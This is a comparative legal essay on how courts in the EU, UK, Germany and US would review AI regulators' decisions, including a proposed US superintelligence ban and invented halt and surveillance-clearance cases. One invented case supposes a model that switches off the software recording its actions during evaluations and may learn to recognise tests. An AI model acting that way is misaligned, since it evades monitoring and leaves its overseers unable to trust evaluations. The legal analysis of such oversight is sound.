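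A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, and the judges would review the technical assessment for manifest error. They would probably allow a challenge to a "request" from the Commission, even if the Commission objected that it isn't binding, because the Commission can fine a company for ignoring one. The judges have more power over the fines themselves, which the Act lets them cancel, reduce or increase. The UK Parliament similarly gave courts more power over fines than over conduct rules for large technology companies.

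The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on a challenge to their use. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages changed by the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and shows no changes in these three articles.

The Commission exercises its powers through its AI Office, which is not a separate agency. The Act defines the office as "the Commission's function", as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Meroni doctrine would therefore become a problem only if the EU gave these powers to a separate agency.

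### A US bill to pause advanced AI

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people at most mental tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.

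After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's head could adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed.

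The bill is not law. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill then, and the president could veto it.

Neither the summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* nor the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* mentions court review. Unless Congress provided otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act would apply to the department's decisions, and judges would give them hard-look review. That review would not cover the initial pause, because Congress would have imposed it. A company could challenge the pause only under the Constitution.

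Hard-look review would also have little effect on the bill's outright bans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes a clause covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six characteristics and would ban developing or even possessing a system with any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. If a model had that capacity, the department would not have to consider closer monitoring instead of a ban, because Congress would already have ruled out that option. The company could dispute only the facts and the meaning of words such as "automate", which US judges have interpreted for themselves since Loper Bright.

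The choice of test matters more when a statute gives the authority discretion, as a separate US bill would. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". The heads of both departments would answer to the president, so neither department would be an independent regulator.

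### An invented order

In this invented case, an independent AGI authority may halt any training run that poses "a serious risk to public safety". Its evaluators test a copy of a half-trained model on office tasks in a sealed network. In 12 of 400 trials, the model switches off the software that records its actions. The developer says the evaluators hinted in their instructions that this software was slowing the work down. When the developer's staff reword the instructions, the model switches the software off in only 2 of 400 trials. Outside experts disagree about which version is the better test.

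The developer offers closer monitoring, with on-site inspectors who would test the model every two weeks and stop training if the results got worse. The authority rejects this because the model might learn to recognise the tests, or become dangerous between them. It orders a six-month halt so that it can develop better tests. The developer must keep paying £40 million a month for idle computers, or £240 million in all.

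Under **Wednesbury**, the developer would have to show that no reasonable authority could have ordered the halt. That would be difficult, because competent experts disagree about the tests and the authority has sided with some of them. The developer's better argument would be that the authority overlooked something obviously relevant. The order would be vulnerable if the authority never considered the reworded trials, which cut the rate to a sixth. If it considered them and gave a sensible reason for preferring its own trials, the order would very probably stand.

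Under UK proportionality review, the developer could argue that the order interferes with its property by stopping it from training on computers it owns or rents. If the court agreed, the authority would have to justify the halt. Public safety is plainly a good enough aim. At the suitability stage, the authority would need to explain what it would do with the six months, because a pause with no plan would only postpone the danger.

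The necessity argument would mostly be about monitoring. If the model really does switch off recording software, that is a reason both to worry about the run and to doubt that monitoring would work. Both reasons are weaker if the instructions prompted the behaviour. A court would give the authority's experts some latitude, though perhaps less than the Court of Appeal gave the Home Secretary on national security in Ammori, since the authority is not accountable to voters. The halt would probably survive, but the judges might find six months too long.

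Under the EU's manifest error test, a court would ask whether the evidence was accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the authority's forecast. Under the precautionary approach in Pfizer, the authority would need to show more than a hypothetical risk, but it would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The developer could not win merely by showing that its own reading of the trials was also reasonable. It would have a better chance if it showed that the authority had not heard its side or had not explained why it discounted the second set of trials.

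**German review.** German judges would first decide for themselves whether the run posed "a serious risk", unless the statute left that assessment to the authority. They could appoint an expert to repeat the trials. If the expert found no accepted way to tell how dangerous the model was, the judges could rely on the authority's view, as in the red kite case, provided it was plausible and came from an adequate method.

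The courts would then consider whether the order was necessary. Under the classical German test, a milder measure counts against the authority only if it would work equally well, so doubt about whether monitoring would be as effective helps the authority. The UK test is slightly more favourable to the developer, because monitoring could count against the authority even if it were somewhat less effective, as long as it did not unacceptably compromise the order's aim.

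**Hard-look review.** A US court would read the authority's record and ask whether the authority had examined the trials, considered monitoring and explained its choice. A few pages of analysis might be enough, especially as US judges defer most to predictions at the frontiers of science. But if the authority claimed that models can learn to recognise tests, it would need to cite evidence. The developer could not win just by arguing that £240 million was too much. Even if the developer found a gap in the authority's reasoning, US courts sometimes send a decision back without cancelling it, so the halt might continue while the authority rewrote its reasons.

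The differences between the tests would be clearer if the authority had never considered monitoring, or if it had decided carefully but new research two months later showed that monitoring would have worked just as well.

| Test | Authority never considered monitoring | New research favours monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesbury | Probably falls, as the option was obvious | Stands |
| UK proportionality | May stand if the halt was necessary anyway | May fall |
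| EU manifest error | Probably falls | Stands |
| German review | Probably falls | May fall |
| Hard-look review | Falls | Stands |

The last column depends on which evidence a court will consider. EU and US judges, and English judges applying Wednesbury, normally assess a decision on what the authority knew or should have known at the time. German courts usually judge an order with continuing effect by the circumstances at the time of the hearing, and UK courts can consider later evidence in human rights cases, as they did in Shvidler. To rely on later evidence under the EU, US or Wednesbury tests, the developer would have to ask the authority to lift the halt and then challenge a refusal.

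### When nobody can rank the alternatives

The necessity stage assumes that a court can compare how well two measures would work. A court could do this for the restaurant's drain, but nobody has records of how often inspectors catch dangerous training runs in time. The halt might even increase the danger if it gave a less careful rival time to overtake.

The balancing stage is also difficult. Suppose the court put the cost of an AI catastrophe at £10 trillion, an invented figure. The halt would be worth £240 million if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 42,000 more than monitoring would. No expert could say whether it did. If the halt lasted two years at the same monthly cost, the required reduction would still be only about 1 in 10,000. A judge who accepted this reasoning could approve almost any halt, because the expected benefit would exceed the developer's losses on any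 plausible guess about the risk.

Delay can also harm the public. The technology think tank ITIF (2026), criticising the Sanders bill, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower families' costs. That objection is stronger against an open-ended national ban than against a six-month halt of one training run, but the lost benefits are no easier to quantify reliably.

One reply is that courts don't need these numbers, because in both Pfizer and the red kite case they accepted an authority's judgement about an uncertain risk once it had investigated properly. An authority would then have the most freedom where it knew least, but a court can limit that freedom by separating what the authority could have found out from what nobody could know. The authority would have no good excuse for not trying to repeat the trials with neutral instructions, which would have taken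 a week or two, but it could not have known what the model would be able to do after another four months of training.

Even if judges cannot compare the halt with monitoring, they can compare it with a shorter or narrower halt. If the new tests will take ten weeks to develop, the authority should explain why the halt needs to last another sixteen. If the order also covers the developer's small translation models, the authority should say what danger they pose. These questions fit the necessity stage, but a US court could also ask them when checking whether the authority had explained its choice.

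### When the ruling comes too late

A six-month halt could end before a court decided whether it was lawful. Litigation over the ban on Palestine Action, for example, was still unfinished in early December 2026, seventeen months after the ban took effect. Under the Sanders bill, ignoring the authority and disputing legality later would be very risky, because some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. For many developers, an interim ruling would therefore matter more than the final one.

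A dispute between Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the US government shows how quickly courts can act. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the administration banned its technology across the government. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and federal judge Rita Lin blocked both measures on 26 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026). She found that the government appeared to be punishing Anthropic for refusing to remove safety restrictions.

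The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported on 8 September that a later ruling by Judge Lin also went against the Pentagon, finding that it had misread the statute and failed to follow the required procedures. She put that ruling on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal. Almost six months had passed since Anthropic sued, so if the government had instead imposed a six-month halt, nearly all the practical relief would have come from the interim ruling.

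A developer would have a harder time getting a safety-based halt suspended than Anthropic had getting the measures against it blocked. Blocking those measures let customers use existing products, whereas suspending a halt could let a developer finish a system that the authority considers dangerous. The judge in Anthropic's case also saw signs of retaliation, but nobody in the hypothetical case suggests that the authority is retaliating.

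The developer would probably fail to get the order suspended in any of these legal systems. An English judge would probably decide the possible danger to the public outweighed the developer's losses. An EU court normally treats financial loss as reparable unless it threatens the company's survival, so a rich developer would struggle to show urgency. In the United States, the developer would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without a suspension, and the judge would also consider the public interest. In Germany, the authority would probably override the automatic suspension by ordering immediate enforcement, with written reasons. The developer would then have to persuade a court to lift that enforcement order.

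A small company about to run out of money would have a better chance than a rich one of getting the order suspended before the full hearing, although its model might be just as dangerous. A judge could compromise by letting training continue up to a fixed amount of computing power with inspectors present, but that would mean choosing the developer's disputed alternative after perhaps a week of argument. A safer compromise would be to keep the halt in place and hear the full case within weeks.

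Courts can sometimes rule on an order that has already expired. US judges may do so if the same dispute is likely to recur between the parties but would always end too soon for a full hearing. German judges can declare an expired order unlawful if the applicant still has a legitimate interest in a ruling. The authority would have to follow the ruling the next time it considered such an order, although the developer would still have lost six months of training.

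### Making a halt easier to review

Legislators could reduce both problems in drafting the authority's powers. They could let it halt a training run for two weeks on limited evidence, and allow a longer order only after it had tested the model and heard from the developer. Each extension would need a new decision with up-to-date reasons. ESMA already has to review its emergency restrictions on short selling at least every three months.

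Short time limits help only if the authority reconsiders the order before each extension. If it copied its reasons from one extension to the next, a developer could spend longer under a series of two-week halts than under a single six-month order. A court would therefore have to examine each extension more closely, because the authority would have had more time to investigate. This follows the idea of double proportionality from the Tesco case, that a more intrusive measure calls for a deeper investigation.

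The AI Act's provision for binding commitments is another useful example. If the developer had to put its monitoring plan in writing before a long halt began, the authority would have a specific alternative to accept or reject, and a court could check the authority's reasons. The authority would also need access to the model. A developer that refused access could hardly complain in court that the authority had relied on too few trials.

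A halt also limits what the authority can learn. After six months of trials on the saved copy, it could know much more about the existing model but still have to guess what another four months of training would have produced. If judges required direct evidence of danger from further training before allowing an extension, the authority could never provide it, but if they accepted the remaining uncertainty as sufficient, it could extend the halt indefinitely.

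## Can either test check an authority that fails to act, or that runs the AI itself?

Both tests are only a weak check on an authority that fails to act. European courts can rule that a state has protected people too little, though German judges do so only when the protection is plainly inadequate. US courts can demand proper reasons when an agency refuses to make a rule, but they normally cannot review its decision not to enforce one. When the state runs the AI itself, the main difficulty may be finding someone the courts will allow to sue.

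### When there is no restriction to weigh

Suppose the AGI authority licenses a company to train a powerful system in a data centre with poor security. The company will not complain, because it has what it asked for. A resident who fears that criminals will steal the system would have the same trouble with proportionality as the insurers in State Farm, because the licence does not restrict her and the security conditions she wants would be harsher for the company, not milder.

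If the authority ignores a warning, there may be no decision to challenge. A state-run project may also go unchallenged. The developer facing the halt order had £240 million at stake and could afford good lawyers, but nobody has a comparable interest in stopping a government laboratory, and any harm might fall on everyone about equally.

### Germany's duty to protect

German judges hold that fundamental rights oblige the state to protect people's lives and health from dangers that others create, as well as not to endanger them itself. The Constitutional Court first recognised this duty to protect in a 1975 abortion case. In another abortion case, in 1993, it held that the protection must meet a minimum standard. German lawyers call this the rule against insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*), as distinct from proportionality, which limits how far the state may go.

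The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned an experimental reactor that would use plutonium. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site challenged the reactor's first construction permit. The regional court hearing the case thought the technology so dangerous that parliament should have written more specific rules for it, and asked the Constitutional Court to decide.

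The Constitutional Court upheld the existing law. Because the choice affected citizens so deeply, Parliament itself had to decide whether to allow nuclear power, and it had done so. The authority could license a reactor without absolute certainty that no accident would happen, but the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident had to be. Applied to AI, this principle would require a very low probability of catastrophe, but the Court gave no figure, and nobody can yet measure that probability reliably.

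The judges added that where there is reasonable doubt, every organ of the state must try to recognise dangers in time and counter them. But they would not replace the political branches' assessment with their own, because there were no legal criteria for making such an assessment.

In its 2021 climate order, the Federal Constitutional Court said it would find a breach of the duty to protect if the state had taken no precautions, if its measures were manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fell significantly short of the goal. Otherwise the legislature could choose its own strategy.

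The complainants, most of them young people, argued that the Federal Climate Change Act was too weak. It required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, and aimed for neutrality by 2050. The Court held that this did not breach the duty to protect. Parliament had not abandoned the goal of neutrality, which would have been manifestly unsuitable, or relied only on adapting to a hotter climate, which would have been completely inadequate.

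The complainants won on a different argument. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that the country has a limited budget of further emissions. By allowing high emissions before 2030, parliament was using up most of that budget and making drastic restrictions on later freedom likely. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Act was unconstitutional only because it lacked sufficient detail on cuts from 2031 onwards. Parliament amended it within months, raising the 2030 target to 65% and bringing neutrality forward to 2045.

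The Court found a restriction it could review, even though the complaint was that the state had done too little. This reasoning would be hard to repeat with AI. Someone could argue that releasing a dangerous system now would force the state to impose heavy surveillance later, but there is no known budget of AI risk to divide between decades. The Court's point about irreversible harm is more useful. People can complain before they suffer harm if nobody could correct the course of events later, and a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

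### The Swiss climate case

The European Court of Human Rights was more demanding three years later. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four individuals complained that their government was not doing enough about climate change. The court held that the right to private and family life obliges states to adopt measures against climate change and to apply them effectively.

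The judges allowed Switzerland less latitude in setting its aims than in choosing how to achieve them. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, explains that states should in principle aim for carbon neutrality within about three decades. Switzerland had missed its earlier targets, as Columbia Law School's *Historic and Unprecedented* (2024) notes. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, a page that tracks compliance with the ruling, Swiss law also had critical gaps, as it set no quantified limit on national emissions.

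This split between aims and means would suit an AGI authority in some ways. A court could require the authority to set a standard for acceptable risk and let it choose the safety tests. But the Strasbourg judges could draw on decades of climate science and on temperature goals that nearly all governments had accepted. Governments have not agreed on an acceptable level of AI risk, so a court that told the authority what to aim for would have to rely much more on its own opinion.

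The ruling has also been hard to enforce. A committee of European governments supervises compliance but does not prescribe particular measures. In September 2025 it kept Switzerland under supervision. KlimaSeniorinnen Switzerland, which won the case, and Greenpeace Switzerland complained in *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen-Judgement* (2025) that Switzerland still had no credible carbon budget compatible with 1.5°C of warming.

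### Refusing to enforce and refusing to make a rule

In the early 1980s, death row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injections. The FDA had approved the drugs for medical purposes, but nobody had shown that they were safe and effective for executions. The FDA refused to act, and the prisoners sued.

In *Heckler v. Chaney et al* (Rehnquist, 1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation, knows best how to use its staff and money, and resembles a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges. It added that an agency that refuses to act generally does not use its power against anyone's liberty or property. This last reason reflects the same assumption as classical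 proportionality, that courts are mainly there to protect people from the state.

Congress can override the presumption by telling the agency when it must act. In an earlier case, judges could review the labour secretary's refusal to sue over a union election because the statute said the secretary "shall" investigate complaints and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. If an AGI statute said that the authority "may" halt dangerous training, an American court would probably not review its decision to ignore a warning. But a court could check whether the authority had complied with a statute saying it "shall" investigate every credible warning and "shall" halt any run that poses a serious risk.

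The courts are more willing to review a refusal to make a general rule. US law lets people petition an agency for one, and in 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA said it had no power to do so and that regulation would be unwise in any case. It argued that the science was uncertain, that voluntary programmes already existed, and that American limits might weaken the president's position in negotiations with developing countries.

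In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four against the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The majority distinguished a refusal to make rules from a decision not to enforce them, because refusals to make rules are less frequent, more often depend on law, and require a public explanation. It described its review as "extremely limited" but still rejected the EPA's reasons. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit any pollutant from new cars that, in its judgement, endangered health or welfare. The EPA could therefore decline to act only if it found that greenhouse gases did not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they did. Presidential priorities were irrelevant to that question, and if the science was too uncertain to allow a judgement, the EPA had to say so.

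The Court did not order the EPA to find a danger or to regulate. The EPA made the finding in 2009 and issued its first greenhouse gas limits for cars in 2010, more than ten years after the petition. It rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the rescission in March, and their case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Environmental and health groups filed another suit in June over the EPA's procedure (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). *Massachusetts v. EPA* is a victory for hard-look review, but a similar delay in regulating AI could outlast several generations of systems.

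Some failures to act fall between the two cases. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of certain antibiotics in animal feed, but it never held the required hearings. Environmental groups eventually sued, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled that the FDA did not have to go ahead. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the Supreme Court has never set out complete rules for reviewing inaction. In Europe, the Council had acted on a similar danger, so it was Pfizer that had to sue.

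English courts have no general presumption against such review, but they can be very deferential. In 2006 the director of the Serious Fraud Office, a prosecuting body, dropped an investigation into alleged bribery in arms sales to Saudi Arabia after Saudi officials threatened to end cooperation against terrorism. Two campaign groups challenged the decision in the Corner House case and won in the High Court. The House of Lords reversed this in 2008, holding that the director could lawfully give priority to the threat to British lives.

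### Who may sue

A claimant needs standing, which means a sufficient connection to the dispute. The basic rules differ considerably.

| Courts | Who can normally sue | Campaign groups in their own name |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Anyone the decision directly affects and singles out from everyone else | Rarely |
| Germany | Anyone whose own rights the state may have violated | Only where a statute allows it |
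| UK | Anyone with a sufficient interest, but only victims under the Human Rights Act | Often, except under the Human Rights Act |
| US federal | Anyone with a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can help remedy | Only if the group or one of its members has such an injury |

The EU rule comes from Plaumann (1963), in which a German fruit importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its duty on clementines. The Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because anyone could import clementines, so nothing distinguished this company from the rest. Perversely, the more people a decision harms, the harder it is for any of them to challenge it. In Carvalho, families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak, but the EU courts refused to hear them because climate change affects everyone. They could have sued in a national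 court and asked it to refer the question to the Court of Justice, but that requires a suitable national measure to challenge.

The German Constitutional Court expressly contrasted its approach with the EU's. Complainants had to show that the law affected their own rights, but it could affect everyone else's too. The court even admitted complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, at least on the duty to protect, though it refused to hear two environmental associations that described themselves as "advocates of nature". Challenging a regulator's licence in the ordinary German courts may be harder, because the claimant must rely on a rule that protects her individually and not only the general public.

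The Strasbourg court did the reverse, rejecting the four women's complaints because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but hearing the association's. Strasbourg Observers (2024), a blog about the court, describes this as a balance between protecting rights effectively and letting anyone sue in the public interest. The judges also found that Switzerland had denied the association effective access to its courts, according to the Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025).

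In the UK, standing can determine which test a judge applies. A campaign group that cannot claim to be a victim can argue that an authority misread its powers or acted unreasonably, but it cannot use the Human Rights Act to get full proportionality review.

In Massachusetts v. EPA, the US Supreme Court majority relied on the state's special position, because Massachusetts owned much of the coast that rising seas were beginning to cover and the majority thought states deserved "special solicitude". It also said that a harm can be concrete even if many people share it. Chief Justice Roberts objected that the requested limits might affect only a fraction of 4% of global emissions, too little to link them to the loss of any particular stretch of coast.

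The Supreme Court has since become stricter about standing. In Clapper (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their own communications. In United States v. Texas (2023), two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests. A state that feared an AI accident would have difficulty showing an injury as tangible as lost coastline.

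### An invented clearance

In this invented case, a government laboratory has built an AI system that searches the whole population's phone and email records and recommends people for closer surveillance. The AGI authority allows the security services to use it with no end date, provided an officer approves each recommendation. The authority publishes a two-page notice and keeps its other reasons secret. A parliamentary committee later reveals that, during trials, officers approved 98% of the recommendations and spent an average of 40 seconds on each.

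A civil liberties group sues, arguing that the system invades privacy, that the authority should have allowed only a one-year trial in a single agency, and that the authority never considered how a future government might use the system against its opponents.

A proportionality review could examine the decision itself. The group has its own phones and email accounts, so a UK court might well accept it as a victim, and the Strasbourg court has often let people challenge secret surveillance without proving that anyone watched them. National security is a legitimate aim, and the system might serve it. The court could then decide whether a limited trial would have been enough and whether a 40-second check is a real safeguard. If it found the clearance disproportionate, giving better reasons would not be enough to make it lawful.

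However, judges would give the security services considerable latitude, and Bridges (2020) suggests another obstacle. In that case, a man challenged the South Wales police for scanning the faces of passers-by. The Court of Appeal found the scanning proportionate because its effect on him was slight, and it refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned. This reasoning would badly weaken a claim about a system that intrudes a little on everyone. Bridges won on other grounds, because the rules left the police too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The group could make similar arguments about the authority's rules and its investigation.

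The argument about a future government is harder to make under proportionality because the harm might never happen. A German court could consider it under the duty to protect, but the officers' approval provides some protection, so the judges would probably not find the safeguards completely inadequate.

Hard-look review suits that argument better because it examines the authority's reasons. If political misuse was an important aspect of the problem and the authority's record did not mention it, a court would probably set aside the clearance. The authority would also have to explain why it thought 40 seconds was enough and why it had rejected a limited trial. It could then write a fuller analysis and clear the system again. Heckler would not prevent this review, because Rehnquist distinguished a refusal to enforce from an "affirmative act of approval" under a statute with clear guidelines,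 and a clearance could qualify as such an approval.

An American court might never consider those reasons, though, because the group might lack standing. Under Clapper, the group would need to show that the system had searched its records or was about to. The committee's report that the system searches everyone's records would help a great deal, but without such an official admission the court would probably dismiss the case.

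Secrecy would cause problems in all three countries. The US government can withhold evidence that would reveal state secrets, and judges sometimes dismiss a case that cannot proceed without it. In the UK, a judge can examine secret evidence in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the group's interests but normally cannot discuss the evidence with the group. The judge could therefore apply either test to the full record, but the group might lose without learning why. In Germany, a special panel can review whether the state may withhold its files, but the judges deciding the main case normally cannot use files that stay secret.

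German claimants may do better to challenge the statute, because it is public. In 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse large amounts of data automatically, because the laws allowed serious intrusions on privacy with too few conditions. The EU courts would probably have little role in the invented case, since the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

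The group's task would be harder still if the authority had built the system itself. There might be no clearance to challenge, only unannounced internal choices. US courts generally review specific final decisions, not the general running of a programme. A legislature could help by requiring a separate written decision before each deployment, but the authority would still be judging its own work.

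### A matter for elected bodies?

Roberts thought petitioners who wanted faster action on climate change should take their grievance to Congress and the president. The judges in Kalkar similarly left political forecasts to politicians. After the climate ruling, some in Switzerland called for leaving the European human rights system, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*. The Strasbourg judges had expected such criticism. Eckes, in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, quotes their reply that democracy "cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" in disregard of the rule of law. She argues that the ruling strengthened democratic debate, partly by making a state calculate its fair share of emissions cuts.

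The objection is strong when an elected body has considered the question and can change its mind. Parliament had chosen nuclear power before the Kalkar case, and German voters could punish it for that choice. An insulated AGI authority answers to voters only through the people who appoint it, fund it and write its statute. That link is weak, and German law expects judicial review to compensate for it. Courts therefore have less reason to defer to the authority than to a parliament, except where the authority has real technical expertise.

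But judges do not have a stronger mandate just because the authority's is weak. They can hold it to the duties that the legislature wrote down, as in Massachusetts, but there may be no statute that settles how much risk of catastrophe a country should accept in return for better medicine or a stronger defence. Kalkar partly solves this problem, because it required parliament itself to make the fundamental decision on nuclear power. A German court could likewise hold that an authority may not decide alone whether the country should build AGI. Parliament would then have to vote on it, and the judges would not have to decide whether AGI was worth the risk.

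Leaving oversight of secret projects to elected bodies may mean leaving it to very few people. The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, whom Parliament appoints from the prime minister's nominees. The prime minister can also remove sensitive material from the committee's reports before publication. In the hypothetical case, most members of parliament would know little more about the system than the group suing over it does.
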